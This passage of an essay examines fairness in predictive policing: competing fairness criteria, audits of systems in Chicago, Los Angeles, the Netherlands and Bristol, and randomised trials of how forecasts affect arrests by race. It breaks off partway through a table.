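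A person-based tool can satisfy a fairness constraint but become useless. In 2021 the US National Institute of Justice ran a contest to forecast reoffending. According to Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, the contest rewarded entrants for balancing false-positive rates between Black and white people. Wheeler, in *New paper*, explains that he and his teammate adjusted their predictions so that nobody counted as high risk, which made both false-positive rates zero. Less crude approaches are possible. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, propose adding a fairness penalty to individual risk scores, much as Mohler and colleagues did for places. But whoever sets the fairness standard still has to check what was lost in meeting it.

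### What the criteria are for

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and came away disillusioned. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that bias audits have become a ritual. His main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether they can predict who will do a job well. One video-interview tool gave an applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that picked people at random would have equal selection and error rates in every group, so it could pass an audit for either.

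Narayanan's deeper objection is that fairness is a property of a whole decision system, not of an algorithm. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within a county, both groups saw similar increases in release, so an audit of the scores alone would have missed the cause. He accepts fairness measures as diagnostics that can alert people to a problem, but says designers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. He thinks people should decide through democratic politics how much disparity to tolerate. He calls making a tool fairer "a bandage for a bandage" when the tool distracts from a failing institution.

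His evidence that audits do harm is weaker than his evidence that they miss problems. He admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms. He also credits campaigners with some successes, including getting British police to change a custody risk tool that critics said disproportionately flagged people from poorer areas.

Others think predictions need standards of their own. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, propose that a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They ask why a model performs worse for some people and whether its makers could have avoided it. On this view, a performance gap is worse when face-recognition software fails on darker skin because cameras are set up for lighter skin than when the gap comes from an innocent statistical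 quirk. A police force would also bear more responsibility than a small contractor using the same model, because it has more power.

Lazar and Stone agree that the justice of decisions matters more than the justice of predictions. They keep the two separate because officials often justify a decision by pointing to the prediction, which would be circular if engineers had already adjusted the prediction to produce that decision. Such adjustments could also let engineers settle political questions that belong to voters. Beigang, in *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness*, similarly separates errors in a prediction from the fair distribution of what follows from it. This is a reason to prefer Wheeler's method to Mohler's. A city council can see from Wheeler's figures how much predicted crime it is leaving unpatrolled for the sake of equality, whereas Mohler's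 penalty builds that choice into the risk map that officers receive.

The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that equal predictive values across groups is the right criterion among the competing ones, and that a procedure that meets it treats people equally. His concern is partly practical, because if several incompatible standards are equally valid, developers can go "fairness shopping" and choose whichever suits their business.

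Hinsch's main argument rests on the fact that a decision-maker, such as an officer looking up a flagged person, doesn't know whether that person will offend. In the first example, a flag has a 40 percent chance of being mistaken in both groups, and Hinsch thinks this is the risk that has to be equal. The false-positive rate describes people already known to be non-offenders, whom nobody would need to score. Unequal base rates alone may also produce unequal error rates, so an auditor has to look at predictive values anyway to find out whether the tool is at fault.

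An obvious reply is that innocent people know they are innocent. Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. The passenger can work out his risk of a false alarm from the error rates, but security staff can't rely on knowledge that only he has. This is a good defence of the staff, but it is less help to non-offenders in group A, who are wrongly flagged 27 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in group B. Hinsch treats their complaint as a matter of distributive justice, and says that even a fair procedure must impose proportionate burdens and fit within a just distribution across society. So he considers passing the test necessary but not enough, which is closer to Narayanan's position than one would expect from his single criterion.

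Hinsch also assumes that the data are reliable and representative. In the example where police recorded only half of group B's offenders, the tool appeared to meet his criterion because the recorded figure was 60 percent in both groups, but the true figures were 60 and 70 percent. For drug offences, an auditor with only police records could not tell whether a tool really met the criterion. A single criterion would not end fairness shopping either, because a vendor could still choose which recorded outcome to predict and where to set the cut-off. COMPAS, for example, had roughly equal predictive values only at cut-offs of four or higher on its ten-point scale.

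## What audits of real systems found and missed

Reviewers of police systems have rarely been able to compare error rates or predictive values between groups. Much of their work has covered more basic questions, such as how people got onto a list, whether anyone kept the list up to date, and whether officers went where the software sent them.

### How people got onto the lists

The Chicago police received $3.8 million in federal grants for the Strategic Subject List and its successor, and hired RAND to evaluate them. RAND concluded that an early version did not appear to have reduced gun violence. The police disputed this, according to Upturn (2017), a research group that studied the list. When RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the department was already using the fifth. Neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions two to five.

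The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) is the fullest official account of the list and covers its last two versions. The office had access to internal dashboards, arrest reports and training material, and interviewed police, RAND staff and a researcher from the Illinois Institute of Technology, which built the models.

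The police department wanted to find likely victims as well as likely offenders. Everyone it had arrested in the previous four years got a score, whatever the offence, including speeding. People who had been shot but never arrested got none, because the department had no identification number for them.

An arrest also counted in full if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. Suppose police arrested a man for carrying a gun and prosecutors dropped the case. His score would still go up, which could lead to a visit under the Custom Notification Program, designed to connect people at risk with social services. Under the department's rules, anyone who had received such a visit could face harsher charges after a later arrest, so the dropped case could lead to harsher charges against him.

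Police staff often didn't know what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed 16 percent as members. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so they didn't reflect anything people had done in those years. Staff told the reviewers that no outside agency could see the scores, but the county sheriff had been using them since 2015, and prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received them.

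The advisory addresses race in one footnote, which says that the people with scores had the same demographic makeup as the people arrested in Chicago. That is true almost by definition, because the list included only people who had been arrested. Critics often say that Black men received 85 percent of the highest scores. The advisory does not give that figure or any other breakdown of scores by race, so it cannot show whether Black people scored higher than others with similar records.

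The Los Angeles Police Commission, which oversees the city's police, ordered a review in August 2018 after civil liberties groups raised concerns at a public meeting. Its Office of the Inspector General published the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* in 2019. The office had LASER's database of 637 "chronic offenders", many of the bulletins about them and location data from patrol cars. It also visited eight of the city's 21 police areas.

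The audit found that LASER's points formula was only one way onto the list. Two of the eight areas did not use the formula, and five took informal suggestions from officers. In the database, 112 people had no points. Among people with detailed records, 44 percent had at most one arrest for a violent crime and about half had no arrest for a gun crime, although LASER was supposed to focus on violent and gun crime. A bias test of the formula alone would have missed everyone added at an officer's suggestion.

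The database didn't record race, so the office looked it up for the 233 people with active entries. It compared them with everyone the department had arrested for serious violent crime since 2012.

| | Active on the LASER list | Arrests for serious violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 53% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |
| Other | 1% | 5% |

The office concluded that the two were roughly alike. This is some evidence that police did not single out Black or Latino people from among those they had arrested for violence, but it doesn't show whether the arrests were fair. The comparison also depends on people on the list having records of violence, and many had little or none.

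The office had more trouble finding out what police did to the people on the list. It read all 2,250 entries officers had logged about them, and for about half it couldn't tell whether LASER had prompted the activity. When officers tried to check on someone, they failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time. Only one complaint and one use of force had an apparent connection to the programme. Worryingly, one area's bulletins told officers to stop the person or "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", although city lawyers had approved a warning that being on the list was not a legal ground for a stop.

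### Forecasts without patrols, and patrols without forecasts

For PredPol, the Los Angeles office could use satellite location data from patrol cars. In January 2019 the cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 predicted squares. About three-quarters of the visits lasted less than a minute, so most officers were probably just driving through. The two squares with the most recorded police time both contained police buildings. A second tracking system, in which officers logged their own visits, gave very different totals. For 2018 it recorded nine hours of PredPol patrols in the Harbor area, while PredPol's own system recorded 373 hours.

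The office could not determine whether PredPol reduced crime. It judged the effect on residents to be limited, because most police car visits were short and most squares received only a few a month. But even a brief visit gives an officer enough time to see someone and start a stop.

Journalists at The Markup and Gizmodo found PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them, made for 38 police agencies between 2018 and 2021. The more Black and Latino residents a neighbourhood had, the more likely the software was to predict a crime there. Some neighbourhoods went years without a prediction, while a few had more than 11,000. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for the area around one low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. Elgin's deputy police chief called the software "bias-by-proxy".

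PredPol's chief executive replied that the forecasts followed reported crime and directed officers to the people most at risk of becoming victims. The journalists had no separate measure of crime to test this against. They pointed to federal surveys in which white and better-off victims were less likely to call the police, so part of the disparity could come from who reports crime. They established a large disparity in selection rates but could not say how much of it was error.

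PredPol told police departments not to use its software to forecast drug crimes, because officers have so much discretion over them, but audits found that four departments did so anyway. The police chief of one, Piscataway in New Jersey, didn't recall being told not to. This finding partly answers critics of Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation, who had objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime.

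The journalists also collected records of more than 270,000 arrests in 11 cities and found that places with many predictions tended to have high arrest rates already, which makes it hard to tell what the software added. At the Elgin complex, an officer arrested a man for trespassing and possessing a weapon during a period when PredPol had predicted crime there. His girlfriend, who lived in the complex with their three children, then received an eviction notice, which she blamed on the arrest. The police said that the prediction had played no part and that they were often at the complex because of other programmes. If they were right, even a perfect audit of PredPol would not have covered what happened to this family.

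Only one of the 38 agencies, in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a few days of data on where its officers had gone. The Markup's follow-up, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), found that officers there reported visiting 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, or about one in 184. If other departments ignored the software to the same extent, the racial disparity in forecasts would have had little effect on patrols. The Los Angeles figures suggest that departments varied a great deal in how much they followed the forecasts.

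The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) assessed each algorithm against a set of basic requirements, and three met them all. The police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) was among the six that did not, partly because the police were not checking it for bias. The audit did not examine the forecasts or the patrols, so it found that a safeguard was missing but did not establish whether there was discrimination.

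That safeguard was warranted because of the data CAS used. The system divided the country into squares of 125 metres and counted recent crimes and known suspects living near each one, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the government's public list of its algorithms. VICE reported that CAS had also used demographic data such as the number of single-parent households, benefit recipients and "non-Western immigrants". An auditor could have compared the forecasts with and without those variables to see how far they moved patrols towards immigrant neighbourhoods.

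### A bias check in Bristol

The newest review of a police system concerns Avon and Somerset Police, which covers Bristol in England. The force built at least 23 predictive models, including one for an app designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess describe how journalists used public records requests to obtain more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of the models and gave them to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms.

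Eticas found that most of the models had low precision, or predictive value. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people a burglary model flagged as high risk would have gone on to offend. The force replied that it had never deployed that model, and that an automated process had kept scoring it. According to the force's latest figures, the model in the offender app is right about three in four of the people it flags, but it misses two in three of those who go on to offend.

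The force had its own "bias check app", which compared the average risk scores of white people and people of colour and reported no significant difference. Eticas considered this inadequate. Two groups can have the same average score even when police action would affect them differently. If everyone in one group scores 50, while half of the other group score 90 and half score 10, both groups average 50. Officers who act on scores above 80 will then act on half of the second group and on nobody in the first. The app also put all people of colour into one category, which can hide differences among them, as the "Asian" category did in the West Midlands search data. Eticas found no more detailed testing by ethnicity, gender or social class.

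The force said its dedicated ethics group had never met because no model had posed a potential ethical issue. Its earlier ethics committee had warned in 2016 that it must make sure there was no bias.

Some reviewers have found faults that an ordinary technical check should catch. *Risky use of algorithms by probation services*, by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), reported that someone had swapped the formulas in a tool for predicting reoffending. The tool had never worked correctly and misjudged the risk in about a quarter of cases. Probation officers, not police, used it, but the case shows that even a narrow audit can be useful.

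### What the reviews changed

Most of these systems have since closed, but the timing gives little reason to credit the audits. Chicago's police told the Inspector General in August 2019 that they meant to end their programme. They ended it on 1 November, more than two months before the advisory came out. The federal grant had run out in September, and the department had made no plan to replace the money. It had also never obtained a copy of the model from the institute that built it.

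Los Angeles suspended the LASER database in August 2018, when the review had just begun. In April 2019 the police chief announced changes to the programme, which the Associated Press (2019) reported as a concession to the audit and to privacy groups. The department kept PredPol with some changes that October, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported, but later abandoned it. Public pressure and the prospect of an audit seem to have mattered at least as much as the published findings.

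The Dutch police started phasing out CAS in December 2025, three and a half years after the Court of Audit's report. The justice minister told parliament that they did so because it had never been clear how much CAS helped, it no longer met the police's own standards, and fixing it would have cost more than it was worth (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026). He said that the police had changed the algorithm several times, partly because of concerns about discrimination, and had stopped using neighbourhood statistics after 2022. He also said that they had received no indication of actual discrimination, but this is weak reassurance because they had not been checking CAS for bias in 2022.

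One closure did follow a finding of bias. The Dutch police had used another tool since 2015 to predict which individuals would become violent. Journalists at Follow the Money found that the tool consistently gave higher scores to people of Antillean, Moroccan or Somali background until mid-2017, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*. The police had never evaluated whether the tool worked.

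Closing a tool did not necessarily end what police did with it. Chicago's Custom Notification Program continued after the scores were discontinued, and people officers referred by other means could still face the harsher charges. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General advised the police department to find out whether evidence supported those other methods. Because an officer's hunch about who is dangerous is also a prediction, this was a sensible recommendation, and it went further than most bias audits do.

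### What outsiders are allowed to see

Much of this evidence became public by accident or under legal pressure. The Markup's analysis depended on files that PredPol had failed to secure. Chicago released its scores only after a newspaper took legal action. In Bristol, reviewers from Social Finance wanted to test models that scored children's risk of exploitation, but nobody could find the source code. John Pegram, who leads a local police accountability group, asked the force in 2024 how it was using his data. It refused to tell him, and did not confirm that he was in the offender app until he had hired lawyers.

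Disclosure laws are of limited help to auditors. New York City requires bias audits for some hiring software. For police technology, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance tool, describing what it does and the rules for using it. Even when such a policy covers a forecasting tool, nobody can test the tool by reading it. An outside auditor would need the past forecasts, the records that produced them and a log of where officers went. To judge what happened after a forecast, the auditor would also need a record of which stops it led to. The Los Angeles inspectors had nearly all the other records but not that one, so they could not measure LASER's effect on people.

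The Dutch public register is better in some ways, because it explains how CAS turned records into forecasts and lets readers check official statements. The minister told parliament that the data on crime came from reports by citizens and businesses, but the register shows that the model also counted known suspects living nearby. Who becomes a suspect depends partly on whom the police investigate. When a member of parliament asked how many people the police had checked solely because of a risk score, the minister gave no number and answered that the law requires separate grounds for checking an individual.

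Canada has no formal, government-led audits of police algorithms at all, as Butt (2026), in *Illusion of AI neutrality*, points out.

### Could a wider audit answer the structural objection?

The criminologist Pamela Ugwudike thinks auditors should examine the theory behind a system as well as its data. PredPol, for example, depends on the assumptions that one crime leads to others nearby, that police presence will prevent them, and that police records give a fair picture of crime. An auditor who looks only for faulty records or unequal error rates may never question these assumptions.

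In such an audit, developers would have to state their theory, and the auditor would work out how that theory shapes the way the data are interpreted in the model. For drug offences, for example, the auditor would check whether the model was treating patterns in police activity as patterns in crime. The auditor could also ask whether patrols would only move crime to the next street.

Some assumptions would survive this. Jabri's study found that patrols in predicted squares reduced serious crime, which supports the belief that police presence deters it. The same theory could be sound for burglary and misleading for drugs, so an auditor would have to test it separately for each type of crime. Developers' assumptions are only part of the problem, however. LASER's formula involved hardly any theory, and its troubles came mostly from how police used it.

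*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, August 2026) proposes starting with the institution that wanted the system. Its main example comes from American health care, where an algorithm that chose patients for extra help predicted their future costs instead of their medical needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with similar illnesses, so the algorithm ranked them as less needy than they were. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The algorithm predicted costs well, but costs were the wrong target.

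Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. These questions have useful answers for the systems reviewed here. LASER's designers defined the problem as removing offenders from neighbourhoods, and compared their work to a surgeon removing tumours with a laser. Chicago's police did not control their own model. Police in four of the eight Los Angeles areas that the inspectors visited never wrote to the people they had listed, which made it hard for those people to contest a decision they didn't know about.

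The Los Angeles inspectors also examined the programme's purpose. They found that its goal had drifted from removing people to deterring them, and they backed the department's plan to move towards support and deterrence. They advised it to restrict who could be listed and how often officers could contact them. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, had a more basic objection, which better records and consistent rules would not have met. According to Courthouse News, it said that the tools relied on data from racial profiling and disproportionately targeted people who were poor or not white.

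A power test might come closer, because its first question includes why an institution chose an AI system and what would happen without one. But removing the software is the wrong comparison for the structural objection, because the police would still have patrolled the same neighbourhoods without LASER. The auditor would have to ask what would happen if the city responded to the same risk without police, for instance with outreach workers or with street lighting, as in Newark.

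An auditor with enough time and a broad enough mandate could investigate that by comparing how much crime each response prevented and how many innocent people it led officers to stop or search. This would be closer to an evaluation of city policy than to a bias audit, and someone would still have to decide how many extra searches are justified to prevent a robbery. Ragnedda and Ruiu want the people affected to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone deploys it, which would give residents a part in that decision.

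They also say that their test needs no new regulator, because officials could add it to existing assessments and purchasing reviews. This makes it easy to adopt, but it could leave the police, or the bodies that already oversee them, to decide how thoroughly to pursue its questions. The inspectors in Chicago and Los Angeles could recommend changes to a programme but could not move money from the police to another service. Even if they had concluded that a patrol was the wrong response, the city's elected officials would have decided whether to move the money.

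## Whether police action, rather than the algorithm, is the main cause

If police would patrol the same neighbourhoods without the software, the software may not be the cause of unequal arrests. In *Predictive policing and algorithmic fairness*, Hung and Yen (2023) argue that police action is the main cause of discrimination in predictive policing, and that revising the algorithm can do little to reduce it. They support this with a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared arrests on days when officers followed an algorithm's map with arrests on days when they followed a human analyst's.

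### Where bias could enter

Hung and Yen begin with Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which gave Black men 85 percent of its highest scores although they made up about 15 percent of the city's population. They don't treat that gap as proof of discrimination. Black men were about 72 percent of the city's homicide victims in 2017, and the model's inputs included how often someone had been shot, so part of the disparity reflected who was in danger.

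They identify four possible sources of bias: the police data a department chooses to feed into the model (input), what the department has the model predict (output), the data from which the model learns (training), and police action itself (structure). Police action here means where commanders send officers and what officers decide when they get there, so far as this systematically reflects wider social practices. Engineers can change the first three sources but not police action, which also produces the arrest records that go into the model. Bias in policing can therefore spread to everything the engineers work on.

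Hung and Yen use the philosopher Alex Broadbent's contrastive account of causation to decide which source matters most. On this account, a good causal question has the form "why this rather than that?" Suppose a logician arrives late for a lecture. Oxygen made a difference to what happened, since she would never have arrived without it. But there would also have been oxygen if she had arrived on time, so oxygen doesn't explain why she was late rather than punctual. Her delayed flight does, because the flight would have been on time if she had been punctual.

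Hung and Yen therefore look for a factor present where predictive policing came with racial discrimination and absent where it didn't. They compare Chicago with Kanagawa, a Japanese prefecture whose police also used a predictive system but where nobody reported racial discrimination. They argue that the difference is the history of race-related police abuse in American cities. They add that discrimination continued in Chicago after the department replaced the list with a revised model, which suggests to them that the algorithm does not explain the difference between the two places.

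### The loop that was there before

They also draw a diagram of how police action, records and software affect each other. It has these links:

| Link | Reason |
|---|---|
| Police action → arrest records | Officers make more arrests where there are more of them |
| Arrest records → reported crime | More arrests mean more reported crime |
| Reported crime → police action | The city sends more officers to areas with more reported crime |
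| Arrest records → inputs | Chicago's model used arrests |
| Police action → inputs and output | Bias in deployment and decisions carries over into the model |
| Inputs → output | The model calculates risk from its data |
| Output → police action | The city sends more officers to places with high predicted risk |

Police action, arrest records and reported crime are linked in a loop that doesn't depend on software. A ban on prediction would remove the software's inputs and output from the diagram but leave that loop in place. The software adds more loops, such as the one that runs from police action through arrest records, inputs and output and back to police action. Police action is the only element of the full diagram that is part of every loop. This is the best part of the argument, because it explains why a city could get rid of its software and still send officers to the same streets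 for the same bad reasons.

Hung and Yen also look for direct evidence that police action raises reported crime, which is harder to establish because police go where crime is already high. Chicago's 11th District, whose residents are mainly Black, had the most police responses in 2017, but it also had the most shootings and homicides. They suggest two ways policing could still raise the figures. Officers may record a larger share of crime where more of them are present, which is plausible for drug offences. Heavy policing could also increase crime itself, because it would leave a city with a limited budget less to spend on schools and welfare in the same area.

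The budget argument is more speculative, since a city that cut patrols might spend the savings elsewhere. Neither explanation accounts for deterrence, which would slow the loop.

The diagram also shows the direction of each effect but not its size, and identifying the main cause requires knowing the sizes. The loop that remains after a ban could be nearly as strong as the one before it, or much weaker. Field trials can measure some of these effects.

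### Algorithm days and analyst days in Los Angeles

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues describe the Los Angeles trial, which ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, a police crime analyst and the algorithm behind PredPol separately selected 20 squares per shift, each about 500 feet across, as likely places for burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. A random draw then decided which of the two maps officers got for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers were told to "get in the box" when they had time, and chose for themselves what to do there. The trial produced 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

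The algorithm forecast crime more accurately than the analysts did. Its squares contained 4.2 percent of the targeted crimes, compared with 2.2 percent for the analysts' squares. The researchers estimated that, at average patrol levels, patrols using the algorithm's map reduced these crimes by 7.4 percent. The estimate for the analysts' map was about half as large and not statistically significant. The two estimates were too imprecise to show that patrols using the algorithm's map prevented more crime than those using the analysts' map.

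Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, counted arrests on the same days. This table gives the number of Black, Latino and white people arrested in each division and each group's share of their combined total. The North Hollywood figures for algorithm days are adjusted for the smaller number of those days.

| | Arrests | Black | Latino | White |
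|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill, analyst days | 1,016 | 12% | 69% | 20% |
| Foothill, algorithm days | 1,092 | 11% | 69% | 20% |
| North Hollywood, analyst days | 1,614 | 15% | 57% | 28% |
| North Hollywood, algorithm days | 1,531 | 15% | 57% | 28% |
| Southwest, analyst days | 2,840 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| Southwest, algorithm days | 2,702 | 67% | 30% | 3% |

The shares hardly changed, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Nor did the total number of arrests change significantly in any division.

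Inside the squares, the number of arrests roughly doubled. These totals combine the three divisions:

| | Analysts' squares | Algorithm's squares |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests of Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Arrests of Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| Arrests of white people | 20 | 32 |
| All arrests | 169 | 326 |
| Reported crimes of all types | 1,699 | 3,672 |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

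Officers spent only slightly longer in the algorithm's squares, and that difference could be due to chance, so extra patrol time does not explain the doubling of arrests. Brantingham and his co-authors attribute the doubling to the algorithm's accuracy, since its squares also had about twice as much crime. Arrests per crime were about the same under both maps in North Hollywood and Southwest, and lower under the algorithm's map in Foothill.

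### What the Los Angeles result can bear

Comparing whole divisions is less informative than it looks, because only about 6 percent of the arrests on algorithm days happened inside the squares the algorithm selected. Even if the forecasts had badly skewed those arrests, each group's share of the division's arrests would barely have changed.

Arrests inside the squares are a more direct test, but there were few. In Southwest, where most of these arrests took place, Black people made up 70 percent of arrests in the analysts' squares and 76 percent in the algorithm's. That six-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The trial therefore gave no good evidence that the algorithm changed the racial mix of arrests, but it was too small to rule out a ten-point change.

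Dividing arrests by crimes shows whether officers arrested people more readily for a given amount of crime. But if some crimes were recorded only because officers were there to see them, an extra drug arrest would add to both numbers, and the ratio would understate the increase in arrests. The ratio also doesn't measure what residents experienced. In Southwest, 97 percent of the algorithm's squares were in the same place the next day and 62 percent were still there 30 days later, compared with 27 and 3 percent of the analysts' squares. The algorithm therefore kept sending officers back to the same few blocks, while the analysts moved them around the division.

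That concentration is partly a design choice. The head of the company that developed HunchLab told The Markup in *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) that the company designed the software to spread predictions out, so that patrols would not gather in one neighbourhood. It is unclear whether this made patrols fairer.

The researchers had a financial interest in the result. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol. Of the earlier paper's seven authors, two had founded PredPol, three were on its board of advisers, and two worked for the police forces involved. The random draw gave them little influence over which days looked good, and anyone can redo the arithmetic from the counts they published. Their interest matters more for how they interpreted the results, such as their decision to judge fairness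 by arrests per crime.

The researchers acknowledge the trial's main limit, which is that it cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with. If Black people's two-thirds share of arrests in Southwest was too high for their share of offending, it was too high on both kinds of day. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest, although they think it unlikely that these rose while arrests stayed the same. They limit their conclusion to software that forecasts a few crimes reported by the public. For forecasts of offences that depend on officers' discretion, or forecasts based on arrests, they say pessimism may be warranted. Chicago's list, on which Hung and Yen base their argument, relied on arrests.

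### Squares that officers never saw

In Los Angeles, officers always had a map, so there was no comparison with policing without one. Jabri came closer to measuring what a forecast adds, because some squares in that study were left off officers' maps. Serious crime fell by about 30 percent in Jabri's study, but the results by race are more complicated.

For serious violence, police arrested fewer white people in and around the flagged squares, but there was no clear change for Black people. This can widen a disparity even if no additional Black people are arrested. Suppose that police would arrest 20 Black people and 10 white people in a set of squares without a forecast, but 20 and 5 with one. The ratio of Black to white arrests would rise from 2:1 to 4:1. The evidence for a widening gap was weak for the flagged squares alone and stronger when Jabri included the squares around them. For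 traffic incidents, arrests of Black people appeared to rise, while there was no clear change for white or Hispanic people.

Jabri takes this as a sign that unequal enforcement gets worse when officers know they are in a predicted square. Another possible explanation is that white suspects were easier to deter, which would cut their arrests without any change in how officers treated people. The department kept no record of where its officers went, so Jabri inferred where they were from the map and from a sharp rise in calls about gunfire. Those calls also fed the software's forecasts, which could draw patrols back, although the number of serious crimes fell by several times as much as the calls rose.

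These findings and the Los Angeles ones could both be true. Giving officers any map of risky squares might widen the racial gap in arrests, and an algorithm's map might widen it no more than an analyst's. The Los Angeles trial could not have detected the effect of having a map, because officers had one every day.

The Markup found less of an effect when it analyzed PredPol's leaked forecasts. In 11 jurisdictions, the areas PredPol flagged had the same arrest rate when a forecast was in effect as when none was, which suggests that the forecasts were not leading to more arrests there. But if officers seldom followed the forecasts, as the records from Plainfield suggest, the comparison is weak evidence of what happens when they do.

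### What officers do when they arrive

Other trials support Hung and Yen's emphasis on police action, because similar forecasts had different effects depending on how police responded. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions. Officers in one group only heard about the predicted areas at roll call, a second group dedicated a marked car to those areas, a third dedicated an unmarked car, and a fourth worked as usual without the software. Only marked cars were followed by a meaningful fall in property crime, which continued into the next eight hours. The trial studied crime rather than race.

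The Pittsburgh trial reported in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* addresses over-policing more directly. For a year from November 2017, police made extra patrols in 36 predicted squares at a time, about half a percent of the city. Each square got an average of about 35 minutes of patrol a day. Under department policy, officers were supposed to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. The researchers split each of the city's six police zones in half and switched the extra patrols between the halves every week, using the predicted squares in the other half, which had normal policing, as the comparison.

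Patrolled squares had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the comparison squares, a reduction of 25 percent. The number of Black and other non-white victims was 40 percent lower. Only patrols on foot, not those by car, had a measurable effect. Officers made four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half hour after each one. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances.

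The two rates aren't comparable because the Los Angeles researchers counted every arrest in a square on a given day, while the Pittsburgh researchers counted only those connected with a patrol. Four arrests are also too few to compare by race, and the count leaves out stops and searches. The Pittsburgh researchers call for more work on how such patrols affect relations between police and residents. Still, the trial shows that a department can act on a forecast of violence without making many arrests. If another department used the same squares for aggressive searches, it would be reasonable to blame its orders for the result.

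The choice of forecast also mattered in Pittsburgh. Half the squares came from a one-year average of past violence, which kept selecting the same places and covered 1.8 percent of the city over the year. The other half came from a neural network designed to find temporary flare-ups, and covered 9 percent. The department gave officers the same instructions for both, but the neural network's forecasts brought extra patrols to five times as much of the city, for a shorter time in each place.

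### How far the causal argument holds

The comparison with Japan is the weakest part of Hung and Yen's case because it relies on a lack of reports, and people can't report discrimination they can't detect. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Markup that even in the United States, its members don't learn when prediction software has led to charges. Without the kind of leaks, legal action and inspections that exposed American systems, the lack of reports from Kanagawa is weak evidence that predictive policing there doesn't discriminate.

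Even if Kanagawa's police did not discriminate by race, Chicago would still differ from Kanagawa in many ways besides its record of police abuse, including racial segregation and the level of gun violence. Hung and Yen themselves say that race is a central issue in American law enforcement, and that most of what affects public cooperation with the police in Japan is not racial. On Broadbent's account, any causal difference between the two places could explain the contrast, so the comparison can't isolate policing as the cause. Comparing two American departments that used the same software but had very different records of misconduct would be a better test.

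The change of model in Chicago doesn't isolate police action as the cause either, because the revised model still used arrests, including the trend in a person's arrests and any for weapons or violence. If arrests were the source of the bias, a new model that used them would probably reproduce it. The Chicago case is therefore evidence against relying on minor technical revisions, but the algorithm could still be at fault for using arrests at all.

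The category "police action" is also too broad. When an officer drives to a square because it is on the map, the diagram includes the patrol under police action, although the forecast caused it. Hung and Yen concede that software can cause biased arrests indirectly in this way. A fair comparison of the two causes would have to separate what police would have done anyway from what they did because of the forecast. Jabri estimated the second of these and found that it was not zero.

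Police action has a special status because a forecast can't lead to an arrest unless officers act on it, while officers can make arrests without a forecast. But police presence is rather like the oxygen in Broadbent's example, since police patrol neighbourhoods with few arrests as well as those with many. A contrastive explanation has to show why one neighbourhood gets more patrols or harsher officers than another, and a forecast will sometimes be part of the reason. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, for example, the racial gaps differed between forecasting methods even though the simulated officers always behaved the same way.

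Whether one cause can be called the main one depends on the numbers. Suppose police would normally make 10 arrests a month in a neighbourhood. A forecast doubles the time they spend there, and officers who know the area is flagged arrest people twice as readily, so the total rises to 40.

| | Arrests per month |
|---|---|
| Forecast and readier arrests | 40 |
| Readier arrests only | 20 |
| Forecast only | 20 |
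| Neither | 10 |

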